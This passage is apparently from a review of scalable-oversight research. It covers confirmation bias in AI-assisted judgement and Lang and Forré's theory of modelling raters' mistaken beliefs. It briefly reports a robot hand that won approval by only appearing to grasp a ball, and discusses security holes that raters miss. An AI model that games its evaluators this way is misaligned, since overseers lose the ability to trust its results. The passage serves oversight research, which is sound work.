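For someone who weighs the evidence correctly, this average cannot be positive, whatever the two percentages are. But participants' log-odds rose on average when GPT-4 was wrong, so they made a systematic mistake. They may have overestimated how likely they were to find an error if there was one. Or they may have given GPT-4's answer too little weight at first and corrected this later, whatever they found.

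Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Their experiment can't show how much participants' initial belief in the AI mattered, because both groups heard the same description of it and saw its answer before doing their research. In a better test, researchers would tell some participants that the AI was right only half the time, or have some do the research before seeing its answer. They would also ask participants how likely they thought they were to notice a mistake. This form of self-confidence differs from confidence in one's own answer, and few models of assisted judgement include it.

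The shorter conference version, *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), reanalyses a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues in which people who used a chatbot did better than either the people or the chatbot alone. On factual questions, conversations that ended in a right answer averaged 4.5 messages from the person, compared with 5.6 for those that ended in a wrong one. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the chatbot on the rest. This strategy requires only that people's self-confidence be accurate on each question, and it stops helping once the AI knows everything the person knows. The difference in length is weak evidence that people used this strategy, though, because they may send more messages when a question is hard.

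### Interpreting a rating based on a mistaken belief

If raters are sometimes mistaken about what an AI system did, a company could try to allow for their mistakes. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose a theory of how to do this. In their example, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People rated videos of its attempts and sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because the camera angle made the hand seem to be holding it. Someone who knew what these raters believed could interpret their approval as approval of grasping the ball.

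In the theory, a person values an outcome by its features:

true value = sum of (actual strength of each feature × its value to the person)

rating = sum of (believed strength of each feature × its value to the person)

The company wants to learn the value of each feature from the ratings. Suppose a rater cares only about whether a program works and whether it has a security hole. The rater gives a score of 1 to a program that works but has a hole they didn't notice. They believe the program works and has no hole, so working must be worth 1 to them. They would have given the same score whether they valued a hole at −5 or at +1, so the company can't tell from this rating whether they dislike security holes.

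The rater then notices a hole in another working program and gives that program −4. A hole must therefore lower the score by 5, so the company can correct the first score from 1 to −4. Without a model of the rater's beliefs, the company would see two programs with the same features but scores of 1 and −4. If it treated the difference as noise and averaged the scores, it would set the penalty for a hole at 2.5, half the correct amount.

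Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if the ratings leave no doubt about the true value of any outcome. This can hold even if raters don't understand every outcome, as long as the features of every possible outcome can be built, by adding and subtracting, from combinations that raters have at some point believed they saw. In practice, raters must sometimes notice each kind of flaw that matters, because if they never notice one kind, no number of ratings will show how much they would mind it.

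### Belief model covering

A company is unlikely to know exactly which features a rater has in mind. Lang and Forré therefore require only a substitute model that "covers" the true one. For any values the rater might hold, the substitute must be able to reproduce both the ratings the rater would give and the true value of every outcome. It can contain more features than the rater uses.

Suppose the company's model distinguishes security holes that leak passwords from those that let outsiders run commands, while the rater thinks only of "holes". The company's model still covers the rater's because it can give both kinds the same value, whereas a model with no feature for holes would not cover it.

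The extra detail makes the values harder to learn. If the rater has noticed only password leaks, the company's model does not determine the value of the other kind, although the rater's own model would. The company must then collect ratings in which the rater notices the other kind too, or assume that both kinds are equally bad. Lang and Forré prove that a covering model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one, and that if the covering model leaves none, fitting it to the ratings gives the correct values.

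With covering, the company needs to know less about the rater's concepts, but it must still know what the rater noticed. In the example, the company's model has to show that the rater missed the hole in the first program and saw the one in the second.

Lang and Forré suggest taking both the features and the beliefs from the internal activity of a large AI model. To imitate a rater's beliefs, developers could show the model only what the rater saw, tell it to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version of it. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal and report no experiments. An earlier version might miss different things than a person would, and a model told to think like a person might still internally represent something the person would miss.

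### Does a belief model also need trust?

The theory has no separate term for trust, but trust matters when raters have an assistant. If the assistant reports that a program is safe, whether the rater believes it depends partly on how much they trust the assistant. A belief model would then need to predict the effect of that advice, which is what the models of reliance are designed to do.

A company that knows the right answers for a sample of cases can measure how much a rater's agreement with the AI raises the chance that the AI is right, and weight the ratings accordingly, without knowing what the raters believed. In Jain and colleagues' figures, the AI's verdict on the difficult sentences is right 60.5% of the time. If every wrong rating counts as a vote for the opposite answer, agreement from an unassisted rater raises that chance to 74%. Agreement from a rater who has seen the quotations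 raises it to 77%, but agreement from one who has also seen the reasoning and verdict raises it only to about 70%.

Belief models are most useful when no such sample exists, for example when nobody can tell whether a long, complicated program is safe. But then the company can't directly check whether its model is right about what the raters missed. It could plant known flaws in some programs and see whether the model predicts which flaws the raters overlook, but flaws that people know how to plant may be easier to notice than the ones an AI system introduces.
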